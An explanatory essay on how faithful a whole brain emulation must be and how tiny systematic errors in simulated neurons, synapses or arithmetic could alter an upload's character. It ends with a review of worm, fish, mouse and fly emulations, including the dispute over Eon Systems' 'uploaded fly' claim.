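Suppose each step covers one millisecond of brain time and contributes an error of 10⁻⁸ nats. This is like replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 50.007% of the time. The last column of the table gives the actual distance between the two coins' outcome distributions after one toss per step.

| Steps | Brain time | Total divergence *K* | Pinsker's limit on *d* | Actual *d* for the coins |
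|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 17 minutes | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10⁷ | 2.8 hours | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10⁸ | 28 hours | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 10⁹ | 11.6 days | 10 | 2.24 (no limit) | 0.97 |

After 10⁹ steps, Pinsker's inequality only limits *d* to a value above 1, which is useless because *d* can never exceed 1. The statistics paper *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists an alternative by Bretagnolle and Huber, *d* ≤ √(1 − e^(−*K*)), that works better for large divergences. Here it limits *d* to 0.99998, which is no help either. In the coin example, a judge could nearly always tell which coin was which after a billion tosses, so the high limit is not just a result of Pinsker's inequality overstating the difference.

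The guarantee would be extremely hard to meet over the thirty years that the careful scientist spends on one problem. Guaranteeing that *d* stays below 0.0002 requires a total divergence below 8 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Thirty years contain almost 10¹² milliseconds, so the average divergence per millisecond must be below 10⁻¹⁹ nats, and no measurement of a neuron comes close to that precision.

An upload that fails this test might still be excellent. The calculation counts every departure from the original's probabilities equally, whether it affects a moral decision or the timing of a blink, and it makes no allowance for errors that are later corrected. People constantly correct their errors. If someone mishears a word and asks to hear it again, the conversation may end as it would have done anyway, but the slip still adds to the divergence. To allow for corrections, the engineers would need to know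 which results have to be right in the end.

### Checking small pieces of brain

Yudkowsky preferred a standard that an AI could check on small parts of the brain. The AI would compare simulated neurons and synapses with real ones, and test nothing larger than about two interacting cortical columns, which are narrow blocks of cortex that run through all its layers. He chose this limit partly to avoid what he calls "mindcrime", or harm to conscious beings inside a computation. An AI that tested its methods on whole simulated brains might create millions of conscious people and end each of them after ten seconds.

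A test on this scale is much closer to what neuroscientists can already do. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) uses a model column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. Two such columns would contain roughly a hundred-thousandth of the neurons in a human cortex. Some properties also seem to change little in circuits larger than this. When Nolte and colleagues surrounded their model circuit with six more, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, activity in the middle circuit diverged at nearly the same speed as before, so a test on the small circuit would have given almost the right answer for the larger one.

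But accuracy in every small part does not guarantee accuracy in the whole. A human cortex has 16 billion neurons, enough for about 207,000 columns of 77,169 neurons each. If each simulated column contributes 10⁻⁸ nats per millisecond, and the columns' random fluctuations are independent at each step, the whole cortex contributes about 0.002 nats per millisecond. Pinsker's inequality then stops giving a useful bound after one second instead of several days. The engineers would need further reason to believe that the errors cancel out. Yudkowsky himself warned that they may not if they all point in the same direction.

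Local tests can also miss faults that come from elsewhere in the brain. The cortex gets its serotonin from neurons in the brainstem, so a test on two columns could show that they respond correctly to a given amount of serotonin, but not that the simulated brainstem would release the right amount. Sandberg and Bostrom think that modelling all such interactions is probably crucial. When they wrote, scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators and were still discovering others.

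A local standard is also too strict in some cases. An AI that checked each part separately would reject faults that cancel out, such as weak serotonin release and oversensitive receptors. Checking a pair of columns together would avoid some of these mistakes.

Yudkowsky's proposal reduces the need for value judgements. The AI would still need some idea of what neurons are for, to judge whether a model that reproduces a cell's spikes but not its heat is good enough. But it wouldn't need to know what honesty is to learn that neurons turn incoming signals into spikes. He hoped that this modest notion of function would allow enough simplification to make the upload fast. That depends on how sensitive a brain's large-scale behaviour is to its small-scale details.

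### Which details can be left out

Physicists say a system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour does not depend on its small-scale details. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose beam can be simulated accurately without following every atom that produces it. Computers also have scale separation, so a program that emulates an old games console tracks the bits in the console's memory and ignores the electric currents that represented them. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too.

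Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one scale below which engineers can simplify the details. For example, a simple rule for how a synapse's strength changes might replace the chemistry inside the synapse, or average concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that engineers could model small groups of neurons without modeling each neuron. If no such scale existed, they say, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

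Their eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list by workshop participant John Fiala, are points at which engineers might stop adding detail. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in broad terms, as in early AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
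| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and the state of neuromodulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in parts of each cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
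| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins combine into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures are inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions and random movements of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Engineers who stop near the top need relatively little data but a deep understanding of what each region does. Near the bottom, they can rely on well-understood physics but need enormous amounts of data and computing power. Participants in the 2007 workshop informally agreed on levels 4 to 6 as a compromise between these demands. Fiala thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, while others thought it would need at least level 5.

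Evidence since then has not settled the matter. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of spikes is too noisy to carry much information. If so, a model with errors in spike timing might still be good enough. But Nolte and colleagues found spikes in their model that were reliable to within a millisecond, and concluded that the cortex can use both firing rates and spike timing. Single neurons can matter too. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* discusses an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of one neuron in the barrel cortex. This is evidence against stopping at levels 1 to 3, though it doesn't show that a simulation needs to include proteins.

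Details inside a neuron can also have unexpectedly large effects. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* examines how abruptly a spike begins once a neuron reaches its threshold. In the models, a more abrupt start made the single cell less stable but the network less chaotic. Instability that many neurons had sustained continuously shrank to brief, isolated episodes. Simplifying the shape of the spike might therefore change how chaotic the entire simulated brain is.

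Neuroscientists still disagree about the right level. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, about one in thirteen of those they reached. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. Most respondents thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring structures about 500 nanometres across, but not atomic details. There was no clear consensus about the sizes in between. A majority thought it necessary to identify and locate at least some individual molecules. That sounds finer than levels 4 to 6, but a scan might need molecular detail to measure a synapse's strength even if the finished program stores that strength as a single number.

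### Whether the choice of level is a value judgement

If the brain has a clean separation of scales, experiments could discover where it lies. But they can only show that small details make no difference to a particular large-scale behaviour, over some period and to some degree of accuracy, and people have to choose all three. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about long-term memory. A survey about conscience or temper might have produced different answers, and an upload made at the right level of detail for memory could still get the person's temper wrong.

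The period over which an emulation must be faithful matters because some brain processes are slow. New neurons take more than a week to affect the adult brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that engineers could probably leave them out of an emulation that only has to be faithful for a few days. An emulation that must keep learning for years might need them. The same program could therefore be faithful for an afternoon's consultation but not for thirty years of research, so faithfulness, like adequacy, depends partly on use.

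Sandberg and Bostrom also discuss leaving out the spinal cord, which stores some learned control of the body. An upload with a standard spinal cord might spend months learning to move its simulated body. They don't expect this to threaten personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people, but the upload would be less useful. The loss might be trivial to a mathematician who communicates in text, while a dancer might feel that the most important part was missing.

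Even a simple count can hide a judgement of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. They mean this only as a definition of size. But if someone used it to measure faithfulness, a model of a human brain could pass with 8.6 billion neurons missing, even if all of them came from the cortex, which has only about 16 billion. Most people would object much more to losing half their cortex than to losing the same number of cells from the cerebellum, but a neuron count doesn't distinguish between the two losses.

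To avoid many of these choices, engineers could simulate every process that anyone seriously thinks might matter, at the finest level anyone recommends, without ranking the person's traits. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones because nobody will yet know what is safe to omit. But a more detailed upload would need a better scan and more computing power, so it would arrive later or run more slowly. To decide whether the extra safety was worth the delay, its users would need *V* to compare the harm a fault might do with the good an earlier or faster upload could achieve.

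## How can errors too small to notice change a person's character?

An error shared by many neurons can go undetected under the local standard of faithfulness. Yudkowsky imagined an error in each neuron with no more effect than one extra phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. A neuron's heat disturbs it far more than that, so the error would be too small to count when checking that neuron. But if the errors in billions of neurons all shift some larger brain function in the same direction, the person might change.

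### How small errors add up

Take a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the estimates. Each time a simulated synapse fires, its effect differs from the real one's by a random error, typically of size σ. If the errors are independent, some are too large and others too small, so they mostly cancel. The total for *N* synapses is typically

√*N* × σ = 10⁷ σ

Now suppose every synapse also has the same small bias *b*. These biases are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel and their total is *N* × *b*. If *b* is one millionth of σ, the total is 10⁸ σ, ten times the random total.

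A tester who studied one synapse would almost certainly miss this bias. The average of *n* measurements has an uncertainty of σ/√*n*, so the tester would need 10¹² measurements just to make the uncertainty as small as the bias. If the synapse fired once a second, that would take about 32,000 years. But a tester who measured all 10¹⁴ synapses once and averaged the results would have an uncertainty of only σ/10⁷, and would detect the bias at ten standard deviations.

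| Bias in each synapse | Total bias | Total bias ÷ random total | Measurements needed to see the bias at ten standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/10,000,000 | 10⁷ σ | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| σ/1,000,000 | 10⁸ σ | 10 | 10¹⁴ |
| σ/10,000 | 10¹⁰ σ | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| σ/100 | 10¹² σ | 100,000 | 10⁶ |

Under Yudkowsky's limit of about two cortical columns, testers could measure only about 570 million synapses. Measuring each once gives an uncertainty of about σ/24,000, so the test would not detect a bias of σ/1,000,000.

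However, a large total error does not always matter, because the brain's real signals add up too. If σ is 1% of a synapse's normal effect, a bias of σ/1,000,000 changes the brain's total signal by one part in 100 million, which seems unlikely to make anyone cruel by itself.

A small bias is more dangerous where behaviour depends on the difference between two large totals. Neurons in the cortex receive excitation and inhibition that largely cancel. Suppose a neuron gets 1,000 units of excitation, one from each of 1,000 synapses, and 990 units of inhibition, leaving a net input of 10 units. Independent errors of 1% in the excitatory synapses would typically change the net input by about 0.3 units, but if all those synapses were 1% too strong, it would double to 20. A bias this large would be easy to find, since a few hundred measurements would reveal it even if the random errors were just as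 large.

### Which shared errors are hard to foresee

To find a bias by averaging, testers have to know which synapses to average together. If excitatory synapses are too strong and inhibitory ones are too weak by the same amount, the average error across all synapses might be zero, even though both errors push the brain towards too much activity. Testers would see the problem if they averaged the two groups separately.

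They have to list in advance the groups of synapses that might affect behaviour, such as all those that use serotonin. They can't check every possible grouping, and they can't require the errors to show no pattern at all, because anyone can create a pattern afterwards by separating the synapses that are too strong from those that are too weak. To make a good list, they need to know something about how the brain produces character, which the local standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

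The way an upload is made can also introduce the same error in many places. Engineers would use the same equations for every cell of a given type, so a mistake in the equations for serotonin neurons would be repeated in every one of those neurons. More careful scanning would not correct a mistake in the equations.

Errors in tracing the brain's wiring may also be biased in one direction, since a missed synapse always removes a connection. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, discuss a map of a fruit fly larva's brain in which manual checks suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. They warn that such omissions, even if rare, may be significant in total and could erase or distort memories. If software missed small synapses more often than large ones, it would weaken whichever abilities relied most on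 small ones.

### Errors that computers make in one direction

Computers can introduce a bias even when the scan and the equations are perfect. Most simulations of neurons advance time in small steps. In the simplest method, a neuron that reaches its firing threshold during a step fires at the end of that step, so every spike is late by up to one step. Two neurons that should have fired at slightly different moments within a step also fire at the same time.

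Linssen and Koene cite Hanuschkin and colleagues (2010) on this false synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, measured the synchrony in a network of 128 model neurons, each of which excited all the others. They defined synchrony as the variance over time of the neurons' average voltage, divided by the average variance of the individual voltages. This ratio is 1 if all the neurons' voltages rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

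With steps of about 0.03 milliseconds, the simple method got the synchrony badly wrong at many synapse strengths. A second method, which estimated when within each step a neuron had reached its threshold, was accurate even with steps eight times longer. The researchers then compared the two methods at settings where their errors in a single neuron's spike times were equal. The simple method still produced a larger error in the network's synchrony, a difference that a test of single neurons would have missed.

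The false synchrony lasts because the neurons in this network are identical and receive the same input. Once two of them fire in the same time step, they reset together and stay synchronized. *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks* (2011) reports that adding noise removes the effect in a related type of model. Real brains are noisy and their neurons differ, so an upload would probably show less false synchrony than these 128 neurons did. Anyone can check the original result with the code in *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, a page in the manual for NEST, a widely used simulator.

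False synchrony, in which neurons fire together only because the simulation's time steps are too long, could have lasting effects on an upload that learns. In many models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on which of its two neurons fires first and by how much. *Reproducing Polychronization* (2018), which re-examines a well-known network model, notes that the original program used steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than usual. This may have caused false synchrony and so affected how the synapses changed. In an upload, such errors could gradually alter the connections that store what the person knows and values.

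Rounding can also cause a bias. In *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2019) worked with SpiNNaker, a computer designed to simulate spiking neurons. It usually stores numbers in steps of about 0.00003. The standard software always rounded down to the next step, which had made the group's earlier simulations less accurate.

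Hopkins and colleagues tried rounding at random instead. If a number lies three-quarters of the way from one step to the next, the computer rounds it up with a probability of 75%, so the average error is zero. This consistently gave more accurate spike times than rounding to the nearest step. It also beat a standard number format that uses more complicated hardware. In a sum of a million rounded numbers, rounding down makes the total too low by about 15, while random rounding typically makes it wrong by about 0.01, even though single errors can be just as large.

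Engineers can therefore make some errors harmless by making them random, without making them smaller. This works for rounding errors because engineers control the computer's arithmetic, but it would not correct a mistaken belief about how much serotonin a type of cell releases.

### What drugs reveal about shifts in brain chemistry

Drugs that act on neuromodulators shift the chemistry of many synapses in the same direction, so giving them to people is the closest thing to an experiment on Yudkowsky's example. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 89 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or 30 milligrams of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action at synapses. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received which.

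Each volunteer then made 172 choices between amounts of money and numbers of mildly painful electric shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but in some choices an anonymous stranger got the shocks. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out. To measure how much each volunteer minded causing pain, the researchers fitted the choices to a formula. Without its correction for people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, it is

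Δ*V* = (1 − κ) Δ*m* − κ Δ*s*

Here Δ*m* is the extra money from switching to the alternative option, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and Δ*V* is how attractive the switch is. The number κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

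Volunteers on the placebo wanted an average of 44 pence for each shock to the stranger and 35 pence for each shock to themselves. Those on citalopram wanted 73 and 60 pence, and chose to give the stranger 35 fewer shocks over the whole experiment than the placebo group. The effect was larger in people who received more of the drug relative to their body weight.

The volunteers' pain thresholds did not change. The volunteers also rated 16 aspects of how they felt, and none differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple comparisons. So a single dose raised the price people put on another person's pain by about two-thirds without clearly changing how they felt. An upload with a similar shift might sincerely report that it felt like its old self.

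In a second experiment, 86 other volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. People on levodopa no longer cared significantly more about the stranger's pain than about their own, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than the placebo group did. This result is weaker because it only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.040), and a direct comparison did not show that the two drugs affected this extra concern for others differently.

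Studies that lower serotonin partly fit the citalopram result. The review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) reports that modest depletion abolishes people's usual tendency to hold back when they expect punishment. Another review, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (2017), describes an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People with depleted serotonin refused more offers, which means they were more willing to give up money to hurt someone, though many people would call this a sense of fairness.

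None of these volunteers became a psychopath, and citalopram made people more reluctant to cause harm. That isn't always an improvement, since an adviser too reluctant to cause pain might reject a necessary but painful policy. But *Normal Human Variation*, an article on the ethics of enhancement, warns against exaggerating such findings. An earlier citalopram study used imaginary dilemmas about harming an innocent person, and the article argues that it would be rash to conclude that the drug makes people reluctant to stop an attacker.

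The dose is also a problem for Yudkowsky's example. He imagined a very slight error, but 30 milligrams of citalopram is a normal medical dose. If the effect shrinks in proportion, an error with a thousandth of the drug's effect would raise the price of a shock to the stranger by about 0.03 pence, which is too little to count as a change of character. The example works only if the error is larger or the brain responds much more strongly to a permanent shift.

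Some evidence about longer-lasting shifts comes from Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that produce dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) assessed 470 patients in Luxembourg. Such problems affected 15.4% of the 253 who took agonists and 6.9% of the 217 who did not. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the problems became more common in those taking agonists.

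Other studies have also linked dopamine agonists to impulse-control disorders. In the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7% of 613 patients had such a disorder, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's, and higher doses of agonists carried a higher risk. A European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (2021), found that most of these behaviours were less common in patients who had stopped taking agonists than in those still on them. This suggests that the changes often fade when the drug is withdrawn, whereas an upload with a similar fault would keep it until somebody noticed.

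The exact risk of impulse control disorders is very uncertain. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found estimates from 2.6% to 34.8% of Parkinson's patients, and Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients*, counted only 9 cases among 217 patients in Shanghai. These studies did not assign drugs at random, so patients who took agonists may have differed in other ways. Binck and colleagues found that age at diagnosis made little difference, and sex and other medicines made none.

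Even so, about 85% of the Luxembourg patients on agonists had no such problem. The Spanish patients who developed one were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or an impulse-control disorder before they fell ill. The same chemical shift can therefore affect one person badly and another hardly at all. Testers could not assume that an uploading method that worked well for ten people would be safe for an eleventh. Most current brain models could not show this kind of fault, because they leave out neuromodulators.

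### How much variation nervous systems tolerate

There is also good evidence that nervous systems can work well with very different parts. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a circuit that drives the rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in a fixed three-phase order. They built a simplified model with three neurons and seven synapses, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from nothing to very strong.

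About 4 million of the circuits fired in the right order. To see how many behaved like a real lobster's, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the model circuits, all 15 features were within the normal range. Most of the synapses could have any of the strengths tested, even among circuits whose rhythms were almost the same. The exception was one synapse that was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits.

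This suggests that an upload could behave like the original without closely matching every synapse. But 98% of the combinations failed, so the parts can't vary freely. A synapse can be much stronger than normal only if other parts of the circuit compensate. An upload starts with the original's working combination, but an error shared by all synapses of one type might strengthen them without changing the parts that balance them.

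Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether real circuits vary as much as the models do, and whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Later modelling has at least confirmed that such variation is possible. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of model circuits that all fire in the same order, even though seven of their 15 parameters range over more than 94% of the allowed values.

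Neural circuits tolerate some kinds of change better than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that a version of the lobster model copes better with altered synapses than with altered electrical properties inside the neurons. If human brains are similar, engineers should worry more about errors in the equations for each cell type, which affect every cell of that type, than about errors in individual synapses.

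Animals can tolerate some changes that affect all their neurons at once. A crab's body temperature follows the sea's, and warming speeds up the processes in every neuron. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) notes that the crab's stomach rhythm becomes two to three times faster over a range of 15°C, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. The researchers found models that could do this too, but they had to search systematically because finding one by chance was virtually impossible. Crabs have presumably evolved to cope with warm water, but no brain has evolved to cope with the errors of a computer that always rounds down.

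Circuits that look the same can also respond differently to an unusual disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and mentions that researchers can reveal them by injecting current into a circuit. Such differences in an upload might not show in everyday conversation. Prinz and colleagues noted that they tested their circuits under only one set of conditions, while a real lobster's circuit has to keep working as neuromodulators change its activity, so fewer of the combinations might succeed in a living animal.

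Brains also correct some of their own errors. Neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target level, a process called homeostatic regulation. Prinz and colleagues cite evidence of it in crustaceans, fruit flies, mice and rats. An emulation that included these mechanisms might correct many small faults in its scan. But the mechanisms are thought to respond to the activity of a single neuron or synapse, and Prinz and colleagues asked whether such local rules are enough to keep a whole circuit working. If an error made a person less honest, each neuron could still fire at its normal rate, and the mechanisms might not correct it.

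Homeostatic regulation could even create a shared error. If engineers set the target activity for one type of neuron slightly too high, every neuron of that type would adjust itself until it reached the wrong level. If someone then corrected a neuron's synapse strengths, the neuron would gradually undo the correction.

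## How faithful are the brain emulations built so far?

Researchers can't check a human upload for errors like these because none exists, but they have modelled the nervous systems of worms, fish, flies and mice, and have compared some of the models with living animals.

### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as the least a model must include to count as an emulation. They rate a model's internal make-up on seven scales and its observable behaviour on four more: how complex the behaviour is, how much personality it shows, whether the model copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it can keep learning for seconds, days or years.

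A model can meet this minimum and still be unfaithful, for example if every synapse is in place but the neurons fire at the wrong rates.

The table gives the two ends of each internal scale. The last column shows the approximate position of an influential fruit fly brain model, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024).

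| Dimension | Simplest | Most complete | Fly brain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete map with verified synapses | Map of a whole brain |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Nearly the whole body | Nearly the whole brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections change strength, grow and disappear | None |
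| Neuron model | Artificial units that do not spike | Many compartments in each cell | A single point that spikes |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Individual spikes |

Zanichelli and colleagues also scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. The field still lacks standard tests, so they want future tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances as well as predictions of activity. Details that might prove necessary include particular proteins, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons).

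### Worms, fish and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues built BAAIWorm, which models 136 of these neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. They checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does.

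The builders scored the network by comparing how closely the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated in the model and in the animal. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlation for a typical pair was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the builders had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, the score mostly measures how well the tuning worked.

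BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. Like every other worm model, it also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can travel between neurons that have no synapse between them. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated single neurons in living worms and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring diagram predicted.

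Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to forecast the activity of worms' neurons, using recordings from 284 worms and no anatomical data. The forecasts were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Forecasting neural activity is also an important test of models of the larval zebrafish brain, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. In 2025 Lueckmann and colleagues released ZAPBench, a benchmark that uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva. Programs predict what follows a given stretch of activity and are scored by the average size of their errors. The first programs did better than naive guesses but could still be improved considerably. Anatomists are mapping the synapses of the same larva, so later programs will be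 able to use its wiring too. Most models instead combine the wiring of one animal with the activity of others.

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to individual synapses is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is only 0.2% of the brain, and people have checked the mapping of only a small fraction of its neurons. Builders of larger cortical models therefore use algorithms to guess the connections. Eric Wang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to videos (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). It also worked for new mice after a little extra training, and for kinds of image it had not been trained on. But the network is not an emulation, and nobody has a comparable accuracy score for an emulation of a mouse's cortex.

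### A fly brain built from its wiring

Shiu and colleagues started from a map of an adult female fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires if the total gets high enough:

τₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*, τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from its synapses. Without new input, *g* fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds and *v* returns to rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. When an excitatory neuron with *n* synapses onto another neuron fires, it raises the other's *g* by 0.275 × *n* millivolts. An inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. With these numbers, a resting neuron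 needs about 160 excitatory synapses active at once to fire. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275.

They tested the model on feeding and grooming. In one experiment they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis, the tube they eat with. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92 (87%).

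Other predictions were harder to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. The wiring also mattered. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated the main proboscis motor neuron in the model with its original connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 versions with shuffled strengths.

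Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% if the activation experiment is excluded. Several of the failures involved inhibitory neurons. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibition often has no activity to suppress. Another failure involved a neuron that probably works through neuropeptides.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from anatomy and set the remaining 734 parameters by training the network to detect motion. The network's predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments. The model covers only motion detection, and because cells of the same type share parameters, it describes a typical fly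 more than any particular one.

### The Eon fly and its 91% accuracy

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Rules that the team partly chose by hand convert these neurons' activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", and controllers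 already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The visual activity in the video came from Lappalainen and colleagues' model and was "decorative", since it had little effect on the fly's behaviour. Eon Systems wrote that the work did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

The brain model therefore did much less than viewers might have assumed. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps, and the Eon fly has none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same.

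Andregg did not explain the 91%. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article from The Verge, the neurobiologist Alexander Bates noted that the company's technical account did not explain it either. The figure most likely comes from Shiu and colleagues' paper, because the number is the same, Andregg attributed it to the ingredients of their model, and Shiu is Eon's head of engineering. If so, 91% is the share of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits that agreed with experiments, and that model had no body. The figure does not measure how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one, and Eon has published no such measurement.

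A team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which a model based on a worm's wiring controls a fly's body. The team trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. So realistic walking is no evidence that a fly's brain is in control. Eon describes using hand-chosen rules instead of a trained translator, so the experiment doesn't reproduce its method exactly. Reviewers pointed out that the team had not tried replacing the worm's network with a random one, which would have shown whether the worm's wiring contributed anything.

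In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stood by the word "uploaded" but told The Verge there were different levels of upload. The critique argues that, by this reasoning, Shiu and colleagues' 2024 brain model was already a partial upload. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon privately, had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. The brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies called for agreed success criteria in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

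### Whole nervous systems, female and male

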